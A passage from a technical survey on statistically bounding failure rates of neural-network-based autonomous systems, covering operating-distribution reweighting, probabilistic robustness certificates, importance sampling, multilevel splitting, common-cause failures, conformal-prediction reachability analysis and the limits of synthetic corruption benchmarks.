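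Even within the simulator, the average did not hold at every distance. For one network, the regions for position contained the true value for 92.9% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 80.9% of the farthest fifth.

### Modelling how often conditions occur

Reweighting requires knowing how probable each condition is when the system is in use. Wiesbrock proposes describing these probabilities in a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology here is a structured list of the things a system can encounter and the forms each can take. In his main example, a self-driving train, the ontology includes types of track, signals and their positions, weather, and vehicles on nearby roads. Every combination of forms is a class, and each class gets a probability.

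Nobody could write down a probability for every combination by hand, so engineers specify how often each individual feature occurs and describe the dependencies between features with simple functions, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then completes the model. The tester can draw random test cases from it, or assign existing tests to its classes and reweight them. Wiesbrock notes that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results, so the tester has to recalculate it.

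Engineers should divide the classes until a system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. That seems right if the tester also checks how much the estimated failure rate depends on the assumed distribution. In the fog example, the estimate rises from 0.30% to 2.09% as the share of fog rises from 1% to 10%, and recalculating it requires no new runs.

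A limit on the average error rate can also be the wrong requirement. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must not miss a person on the track more than once in 100 million cases. A system that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million would roughly meet that limit on average if the two groups were equally common. The limit should therefore apply to each group, and each group needs its own bound and enough runs to support it.

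### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep such separate records for an object detector. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as clear daytime or fog at dawn or dusk, and count the successes r and failures s in each. With their default starting assumptions, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and a measure of the remaining uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as data accumulate.

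They tested a YOLOv12 detector on the validation images of a large driving dataset and calculated its recall, the share of people in the pictures that it found:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
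| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

In the foggy situation, recall was 5 out of 22. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that result runs from about 8% to 45%, entirely below the overall recall of 65%. Although Herd and colleagues treat recall in fog as seemingly adequate but in need of more testing, their counts already give engineers good reason to suspect a serious weakness. More data would still help, because the interval assumes independent results and several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same picture.

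CUBICS also combines the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this gave the same recall as the pooled count, 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The larger uncertainty includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur. The two recall estimates presumably agree because the weights came from the same images. A fleet that drives in fog more often would need different weights and get a different recall.

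The uncertainty measure depends only on the number of observations and is not a confidence bound. With little data, the estimate depends on the starting assumptions. For the 22 people in fog, changing the assumed recall from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. The single observation of a truck in fog at night was a miss, but CUBICS gives a recall of 0.333, which mostly reflects the starting assumption.

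A larger problem is that each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so most situations would have few or no observations. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy so that related ones can share data. They also assume that the failure rate within each situation is constant and that their list of situations is complete.

### Certificates around a single input

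Some methods apply random testing to one input at a time. The tester keeps an image fixed, draws random perturbations, and bounds the probability that such a perturbation changes the network's answer. This bound is a *probabilistic certificate* for that image.

An early method of this kind comes from Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*. It uses the network's output probabilities as well as its answers:

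1. Run the network on the original image and let d be half the gap between its two highest class probabilities. If these are 0.80 and 0.10, d is 0.35.
2. Perturb the image at random and let Z be the largest change in any class probability. If Z is less than d, the top class can't lose its lead, so the answer stays the same.
3. Bound the probability that Z reaches d by the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td), where E is the average over all perturbations. The inequality holds for every positive t, so use the t that gives the lowest bound.
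4. Estimate the unknown average from 200 perturbed copies. Repeat this 30 times, take the highest of the 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

This takes 6,000 perturbed copies. If no class probability in the example changes by more than 0.30 in any copy, the estimated bound with t = 1,000 is about exp(−50), or less than one in 10^21. The zero-failure formula gives a much looser bound of 0.05% from the same number of copies.

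The difference comes from an assumption about copies that the tester never saw. Suppose one perturbation in 100,000 changes the answer. There is a 94% chance that none of the 6,000 copies contains such a perturbation, and the calculation would then still produce the tiny bound. The theorem by Pautov and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Under that assumption, the chance that the bound is too low is less than one in 10^14. With the rare failure, the standard deviation can be more than 300 times the mean, and the theorem then allows a chance above 99.9% that the bound is too low.

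Pautov and colleagues report a result that fits this concern. They compared the share of images certified with the share that the network classified correctly at every setting on a coarse grid. In two of 36 comparisons, both for combined changes in scale and brightness, the certified share was slightly higher (10.4% against 10.2% and 13.4% against 13.0%). If both figures refer to the same images, at least one image in each of these two comparisons had a certified failure probability below one in 10 billion even though the network misclassified it at a grid setting.

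Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, avoid this assumption. They record only whether Z stays below d, and use the anytime-valid form of Hoeffding's inequality:

ε = √((0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n).

After each new set of perturbed copies, the software compares the share that stayed below d with the required 95%. It certifies the image if the share minus ε is at least 95%, rejects it if the share plus ε is below 95%, and otherwise draws more copies. At δ = 10^−10, it needs about 20 copies to reject an image whose copies all exceed d, and about 6,900 to certify one whose copies all stay below d.

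This explains why the hardest perturbation was among those that needed the fewest copies. Certifying one network under blur took an average of 2,420 copies, because most images failed clearly, while certifying another under changes in brightness and contrast took 9,950. The method still wastes copies on stable images. If the number of copies is fixed in advance, the exact zero-failure formula needs only 449 copies, none of which fail, for the same 5% tolerance and δ.

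Later work extends these methods to other settings. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses perturbations whose distribution is unknown, and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) addresses networks that label every pixel. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) perturbs the internal variables of an image generator instead of the pixels.

### How worst-case proofs differ

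A PRoA certificate allows up to 5% of perturbations to change the answer, so PRoA can certify an image that has a known failure. When Zhang and colleagues shifted images by up to 30%, a grid search found no failure for 62.8% of them, but PRoA certified 79.4%. So for at least 16.6% of the images, PRoA issued a certificate even though the search had found a shift that changed the label.

A worst-case proof allows no such exceptions. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) show how to get one for a continuous parameter such as a rotation angle, whose values can't all be tested. They add the perturbation to the front of the network as extra layers, so the input becomes the angle instead of the pixels. A verification tool can then prove that the answer stays the same for every angle up to some limit.

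*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also calculates a probability, but without sampling. It starts from a worst-case method that uses a linear function of the pixels as a lower bound on the correct class's lead. If this function is positive for every permitted perturbation, the answer can't change. If it isn't, *PROVEN* calculates how often the function is positive when the perturbations follow a known random distribution. Requiring 99.99% of perturbations to be harmless, instead of all of them, made it possible to certify perturbations up to about 75% larger.

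*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) makes worst-case certificates fast enough for real-time use by training special networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. PRoA, by contrast, works on any existing network because it only needs the network's output.

The right choice depends on who or what selects the perturbation. A failure in one case in a million may be acceptable if the perturbation comes from the weather, but that low probability under random draws offers no protection against an attacker who can search for the failing case.

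Testers can also combine proof and sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* first proves as much of a program's behaviour correct as it can, and then samples only the remainder. If the proof covers 99% of the operating distribution, all failures must lie in the other 1%. To bound the overall failure rate at one in a billion, testers then only need to bound the rate within that 1% at one in 10 million, which takes about 30 million clean runs instead of 3 billion. The calculation assumes that the operating distribution is known exactly. If the unproven part actually makes up 2% of use, the bound doubles.

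## Bounding rare failures and chains of stages

Showing that a failure rate is below one in N takes about 3N random runs without a failure, so making N ten times larger takes ten times as much testing. For the rarest and most serious failures, this quickly becomes more testing than anyone can do.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

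Running the tests faster than real time mainly helps with systems that make few decisions. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait is 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second or more, so its expected wait is still at least 1.1 million years.

Butler and Finelli also considered predicting the final failure rate from the improvement after each repair. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Retrained networks may not follow such a trend, because extra training can make them worse, as it once did with TaxiNet.

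Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did similar calculations for self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel for a comparison at 95% confidence:

| What the test has to establish | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 1.6 million |
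| The rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 65 million |

The last row allows for a 20% chance of failing to detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion.

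A fleet of 10,000 cars would need 46 days to drive the first distance and about five years to drive the second. The developers would probably change the software several times in those five years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The death rate for human drivers also changes, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods alongside test driving, including simulation. Besides being faster, a simulator lets the tester choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for that choice afterwards.

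### Importance sampling

This correction is called importance sampling. Each run gets the weight

w(θ) = p(θ) / q(θ),

the probability of its condition in use divided by the probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the average weight over all runs, with passing runs counted as zero. The estimate is right on average because a condition that the test draws 500 times too often counts for only 1/500 as much. Zhao, Lam and colleagues used the method in 2016 to evaluate automated cars in lane changes, in work cited by *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020).

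Suppose dense fog occurs on 0.1% of drives, and a car fails on 10% of those drives and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.01%. A test of 1,000 random runs has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

Now let the tester draw fog in half of the 1,000 runs. Each foggy run gets the weight 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each other run gets 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. About 50 of the 500 foggy runs fail, so the estimate is

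50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The standard error, the typical difference between such an estimate and the true rate, is about 0.0014 percentage points. Plain sampling would need more than 500,000 runs to be this precise.

The calculation goes wrong if the tester has overlooked another dangerous condition. Suppose the car also fails whenever a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens on 0.05% of drives. The true failure rate is then 0.06%. The 500 runs without fog have a 78% chance of containing no low sun on a wet road. In that case, the tester gets the same results as before and reports 0.01% with a standard error of 0.0014 points. The estimate is a sixth of the true rate, but it looks precise because the standard error is calculated only from the failures the test found.

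In the other 22% of cases, the test includes at least one such run. One failure with a weight of 1.998 raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%, more than three times the true rate. The estimates are still right on average, because a few very high ones offset the many low ones. If the tester had drawn no runs outside fog, even the average would be wrong, and more runs would not correct it.

A safer approach is to bound each condition separately. The 500 clean runs outside fog support only an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate there, at 95% confidence, which is 60 times the estimate of 0.01%. Importance sampling therefore measures a known danger efficiently but gives little assurance about the conditions it samples less often. To claim a much lower overall rate, the tester needs another reason to believe the car is safe outside fog, such as a proof.

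The weights also vary widely when there are many parameters, because each run's weight is a product over all of them. Suppose a test has 100 independent parameters and draws the harsher half of each range 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each parameter multiplies the weight by 0.83 if its value is in the harsher half and by 1.25 otherwise. A typical run then has a weight of about 0.13, while a few rare runs have very large weights that dominate the average. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 such runs estimate an average over all conditions about as precisely as 17 plain runs. The weighted runs can still be useful if the failures lie mostly in the harsher conditions.

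### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reject importance sampling for this reason and use multilevel splitting instead. It reaches a rare failure through a series of easier thresholds. For an aircraft that must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, the first threshold might be straying by 0.5 metres. The probability of failure is then a product:

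P(1.5 m) = P(0.5 m) × P(0.8 m, given 0.5 m) × … × P(1.5 m, given 1.4 m).

None of these probabilities has to be small, so a moderate number of runs can estimate each one. The version that Webb and colleagues adapted chooses the thresholds automatically. With 1,000 samples, it could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values of θ from the operating distribution and run them all.
2. Sort the runs by their signed margin, and set the threshold at the margin that the worst 100 reach.
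3. Discard the other 900 values and replace them with copies of those 100.
4. Spread the copies out by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using small random changes that keep the samples following the operating distribution. Run the system after each change, and undo any that takes the run below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure limit, then multiply the shares.

The results might look like this:

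| Aircraft strays by at least | Share of the current samples | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.8 m | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1.0 m | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 m | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.3 m | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.4 m | 10% | 1 in a million |
| 1.5 m (failure) | 20% | 1 in 5 million |

If step 4 makes ten changes to each copy, the calculation takes 1,000 + 6 × 10,000 = 61,000 runs. In the ideal case, where the changes make the copies independent, the standard error is about 24% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need roughly 86 million runs for the same precision. Each further tenfold drop in the failure probability adds 10,000 runs to the splitting method but multiplies the number of runs plain sampling needs by ten.

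Webb and colleagues designed the method for single networks, which can process an input very quickly. One of their motivating examples is a network that advises an unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid a collision. But running a 30-second simulated drive 61,000 times would take three weeks on one simulator working in real time.

If the network never fails, the thresholds keep rising without reaching the limit. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. As they point out, continuing could only have lowered the estimate. But the actual failure rate could still be higher than the minimum, so the minimum is not a confidence bound.

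Splitting can miss a failure region much as importance sampling can. In the example with fog and low sun, the first 1,000 draws have a 61% chance of containing no low sun on a wet road. If the worst runs are then all foggy, every later sample starts as a copy of a foggy run, and small changes may never lead from fog to low sun. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh draws can reveal the problem, since some repetitions would give a much higher estimate. Like guided search, splitting needs a margin that rises as failure approaches.

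The quantity that splitting estimates, the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure, now has its own standardised benchmark, *PRBench* (2025).

### When a mistake in any stage causes a failure

Testers can also avoid measuring a very small rate directly by testing each stage and combining the results. Suppose a detector goes wrong on 1% of drives and a planner on 1%, and either mistake causes a crash. The crash rate is then at most

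1% + 1% = 2%.

This is the union bound, and it holds however the mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the true rate is 1.99%, so the bound is almost exact. If both stages always go wrong on the same drives, the rate is 1%.

The 1% for each stage is usually an upper bound from a test, which could be wrong. To be 95% confident in the 2% total, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each stage. That takes 368 clean runs per stage, or 736 altogether. Testing the whole system would need only 149 clean runs to support the same bound. Separate tests are therefore worthwhile mainly when they take much less time or money than system tests, or when a proof can replace one of them.

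The planner must also be tested on the kind of inputs it will get from the detector in use. If the tester counts a detection as correct when it is within half a metre, the planner has to cope with any error of up to half a metre, including one that persists for the whole drive.

The union bound becomes very loose if the tester applies it to single images. If the detector is wrong on 0.1% of images and each drive has 600 of them, the bound on the share of drives with a mistake is 600 × 0.1%, or 60%. But if the mistakes come in bursts of 60 images, only 1% of drives have a mistake. The tester can avoid this problem by counting each drive with any mistakes once.

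### When a backup stage fails for the same reason

Many systems have a backup, so that an accident happens only if two stages fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle on 1% of drives. If their failures are independent, both miss it on

1% × 1% = 0.01% of drives.

But if heavy snow on 1% of drives blinds both sensors, and neither fails otherwise, both miss it on 1% of drives. This common-cause failure makes the accident rate 100 times as high as it would be if the sensors failed independently. Each sensor's own failure rate is still 1%, so testing them separately would show nothing unusual.

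The shared cause doesn't have to disable both sensors every time. Suppose each sensor has a 50% chance of failing in snow and about a 0.5% chance otherwise, with no other connection between them. Each still fails on 1% of drives overall, but they fail together on about 0.25% of drives, or 25 times the rate you would get by multiplying their individual failure rates. A tester can find the dependence by varying the snow and recording both sensors in every run.

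Without an assumption about how the failures are related, the only safe upper bound on the joint rate is the lower of the two separate rates, here 1%. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption can matter with an example of three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour, at one input per second, is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%.

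Testing can't establish independence at such low rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Independence would predict a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures, which would seem to support independence even though the true joint rate is 1,000 times higher. To rule out such dependence, the tester would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which the backup was supposed to make unnecessary.

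At higher failure rates, experiments can detect the dependence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Adding a second network can create the same problem. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested a system that judges whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows cancer. One channel searches a collection of labelled photographs for similar cases and takes the majority label. The other is a model that combines vision and language. It examines the photograph, sees the search results and gives its own answer. The researchers deliberately perturbed 344 photographs to mislead the system, and compared two versions that differed only in whether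 the lesion was cropped before or after the search:

| Order | Both channels wrong | Expected if independent | Faulty cases in which the channels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop first, then search | 55% | at most about 44% | 29% |
| Search with the full image | 35% | about 32% | 57% |

The "expected" column shows the product of the published shares, which is how often both channels would fail if they failed independently. With the full image, for example, the second channel was wrong in 73% of cases and the search in about 43%, so the expected share is about 32%. The measured share was 35%, and the difference could be chance. With the crop-first order, the channels clearly failed together more often than independence would predict.

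A case is faulty if at least one channel is wrong. Comparing the two answers detects the fault only if the other channel is right, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree. With the crop-first order, both channels are wrong in 71% of faulty cases, so the check misses them. Accuracy on unperturbed photographs did not reveal this problem, since it was almost the same for both orders (0.772 and 0.766, averaged over the two classes).

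Part of the dependence came from the search results that the second channel sees. When Paul and colleagues removed these from its input, joint errors fell from 55% to 38% with the crop-first order and from 35% to 28% with the other. On photographs from a second institution, both channels were wrong in 49% and 31% of cases, respectively. All these percentages come from a deliberate manipulation, so they don't show how often the two channels would fail together under ordinary blur or poor lighting.

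### From perception error to a guarantee for the whole system

When a stage estimates a position, the tester can bound the size of the stage's error and calculate how the rest of the system could behave given any error up to that size. Counting the stage's mistakes makes little sense because its estimates are always slightly wrong.

Suppose a vehicle corrects half of its estimated distance from the centreline at every step. Let y be its true distance and v the error in the estimate. The next distance is

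y − 0.5 × (y + v) = 0.5y − 0.5v.

If the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the line and the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, it can be at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres away after one step. After two steps the maximum is 0.625 metres, and it approaches 0.5 metres with further steps. The vehicle therefore stays within a 1.5-metre limit, even if every error points in the same direction. If the error could be as large as 2 metres, the maximum after two steps would be 1.75 metres, so the calculation couldn't rule out a failure.

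Reachability analysis calculates a set of states at each step that contains every state the system could be in. The result covers every possible sequence of errors within the bound, so the tester doesn't have to assume that errors in successive images are independent.

The bound on the error can come from *conformal prediction*. The tester runs the system N times, records the largest perception error in each run, and sorts these N errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, the bound is the error at position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up, which is the 1,426th error for 1,500 runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places in the order, so it stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. Using the largest error in each run makes the bound cover the whole run, without dividing the permitted 5% chance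 of exceeding it among the run's steps.

If the network is inaccurate only in certain states, a single error bound is needlessly loose for the others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the system's possible states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. By the union bound, the probabilities of these bounds failing must add up to no more than 5%. If seven regions share this equally, each region's bound may fail in 0.71% of runs. The reachability analysis then uses the bound for whichever region the system could be in.

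One of their tests uses Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and another chooses the thrust. Geng and colleagues blurred the images, which made the position estimates much worse in some places than in others. They used 500 runs of 90 steps to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to check them. They compared the results with an existing method whose bounds depend on the time step instead of the position:

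| Bounds | Total width of the sets over all steps | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time step (narrowest result) | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using seven regions gave sets 21% narrower in total than the best time-based bounds, but took over five times as long to compute. The calculation slows down when a set overlaps several regions, because the software has to follow each possibility separately. It took more than ten days, which is a long time for a car described by only a position and a velocity.

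The statistical error bounds are hardly loose, since they held in about 95% of test runs, as intended. The time-based bounds held slightly less often than that, which could be due to chance. Most of the looseness comes from the reachability analysis, which has to allow for the worst sequence of errors at every step and encloses each reachable set in a simpler shape. The last column doesn't measure this looseness, because it covers only the perception errors.

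The guarantee also allows the car to leave the calculated sets in up to 5% of runs. A much stricter guarantee would again require a very large number of runs. To get any finite bound for a region with a permitted error of α, the tester needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. If a total permitted error of one in a million is split equally among seven regions, the minimum is almost 7 million runs.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that engineers know exactly how the car moves and how its controller responds. For systems without an accurate model, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that work from recorded data. Some of these look for a *barrier certificate*, a function whose value separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and never rises as the system moves. Finding a valid certificate proves that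 the system stays safe, without calculating a set for each step, but failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is safe.

The second assumption is that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Changing the controller can violate this even if the camera, network and weather stay the same, because the vehicle then visits different places. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) note in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this affects safety filters based on conformal prediction, such as the earlier one for taxiing aircraft. By blocking some actions, such a filter may change which states the aircraft visits.

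Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits a state, so they remain valid under a new controller. The method calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate and uses the union bound to ensure that all the intervals hold together with a chosen confidence. The filter then tracks every belief about the aircraft's position that is compatible with the intervals, and allows an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of them. The full calculation was practical only for the smaller test problems. A version that samples some of the possible beliefs needs less computation and could handle larger problems, but it has no such guarantee.

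The intervals allow the rates to differ somewhat in use, but the guarantee applies only while the true rates stay inside them. If the calibration images contained no fog, fog could make the network confuse two positions far more often than the intervals allow.

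## Disturbances that cannot be described by parameters

A tester can only run conditions that the software can generate, so a bound from simulated tests applies only inside the parameter space Θ. Thousands of runs without a failure in rain, fog and low sun do not show what the car will do when a mattress falls off the lorry in front. Disturbances stay outside Θ for four reasons, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

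### Why a disturbance stays outside the parameter space

Sometimes nobody has thought of the disturbance, as with the shadow that caused TaxiNet to fail. No number of runs in a simulator without shadows would have revealed that failure.

Sometimes engineers know about a disturbance, but no simulator renders it faithfully. The TaxiNet tests left out light rain for this reason. A poor rendering is harder to notice than a missing one. If simulated glare is weaker than real glare, the records show that the system passed in glare, although nobody has tested it in glare as strong as the real kind.

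Other disturbances, such as dirt that can cover any part of a lens, have too many dimensions to sweep with a grid, so their failures can't be fully mapped. However many numbers each draw sets, 299 random runs without a failure still support a 1% bound on the failure rate. But the draws have to follow the operating distribution, which is hard to specify for so many numbers. For example, if the software decides separately for each pixel whether it is dirty, it produces an even speckle and almost never a smear across half the lens.

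Finally, some disturbances have no natural scale. Changing "wait behind the line" to "wait beyond the line" replaces one word and reverses the instruction, while a complete rewrite can keep the meaning intact. There is also no way to measure whether one document is twice as misleading as another. A tester can still run examples and count the failures, but without a scale, there are no values between two passing examples to draw conclusions about, and a guided search has no direction to move in.

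### How untested conditions limit the bound

Let u be the probability that a condition in use lies outside Θ, and let p be the failure rate in use inside Θ, reweighted if the test drew conditions with other frequencies. In the worst case, the system fails in every condition outside Θ, so the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − u)p + u.

With p = 0.1% and u = 1%, this is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. The table shows what more testing inside Θ achieves if u is known:

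| Clean runs inside Θ | Bound on p at 95% confidence | Overall bound if u = 1% | Overall bound if u = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 1.99% | 1.01% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.11% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% | 1.00% | 0.01% |

If u is 1%, raising the number of runs from 3,000 to 3 million lowers the overall bound by only a tenth of a percentage point. Runs inside Θ cannot lower u, because they contain no conditions from outside Θ. Engineers can lower u by extending Θ or by keeping the system out of conditions they haven't tested. For example, if an operator forbids automated taxiing at night, darkness no longer counts towards u.

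A disturbance that is simulated poorly also belongs in u, unless the tester has evidence that the simulated version causes failures at least as often as the real one.

The worst case may be far too pessimistic. If the system fails in only a share f of the conditions outside Θ, the overall rate is (1 − u)p + uf. With f = 10%, the 1.1% in the example falls to about 0.2%. But the runs inside Θ can't show that f is small without a reason to think that success there carries over to other disturbances.

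### Whether robustness to synthetic disturbances carries over

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for such a carry-over in 204 image classifiers. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the standard ImageNet test set. People classify the two sets about equally well, but the networks do worse on the new photographs. The differences between the sets are hard to describe explicitly, so ImageNetV2 is a good stand-in for a disturbance that nobody has thought of.

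A network with higher accuracy on the old photographs usually has higher accuracy on the new ones too. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 networks trained without any special measures. The curve predicts a network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. *Effective robustness* is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

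ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on old photographs).

If the curve predicts 70% and the network scores 72%, ρ is 2 percentage points.

Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, calculated in the same way, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Larger and more varied training data was the main exception, but it didn't help much. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images showed no improvement.

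Developers often train networks on edited copies of their images, a technique called data augmentation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that the benefit depends on how much the edits resemble the test corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays resisted motion blur without having been trained on it, while networks trained on colour changes didn't.

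They measured resemblance by using a trained network's internal features to calculate how close the nearest training edit came to each test corruption. They did this for 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of 15 corruptions, closer resemblance went with fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6).

They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that a network with ordinary training made about the same number of errors on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each type of augmentation took off that network's error rate:

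| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (edits chosen to improve ordinary accuracy) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of several common edits) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (also alters images inside another network) | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its benefit, while AugMix kept more than half. Broad mixtures of edits probably transfer better because one of the edits is more likely to resemble a new corruption. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

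This could also settle a disagreement from 2020. Hendrycks and another team had reported that synthetic edits help with real changes in images, and Taori and colleagues confirmed a large benefit from DeepAugment and AugMix (ρ = 11.2 points) on a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over where the synthetic and real changes look alike, but they didn't test this on real disturbances.

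### Newer evidence from street scenes and the road

A later study compared synthetic corruptions directly with real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and had learned from a standard set of city images. They measured each network's score on synthetic corruptions at level 3 and on real pictures taken in rain, snow, fog and darkness, then calculated the correlation across the networks:

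| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four together | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than performance on synthetic fog did, so the name of a synthetic disturbance is a poor guide to which real one it resembles. This may be partly because the usual fog overlay fades near and far objects equally.

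Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers needn't photograph real bad weather, but their own results for fog and night don't support this. Much of the correlation may also come from general accuracy, because better networks tend to score higher on every set of pictures. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they didn't remove this effect. A high correlation also doesn't mean that synthetic and real disturbances lower scores by similar amounts. If synthetic snow lowered every network's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 40, the correlation would be perfect, but a test with synthetic snow would badly underestimate the loss from real snow.

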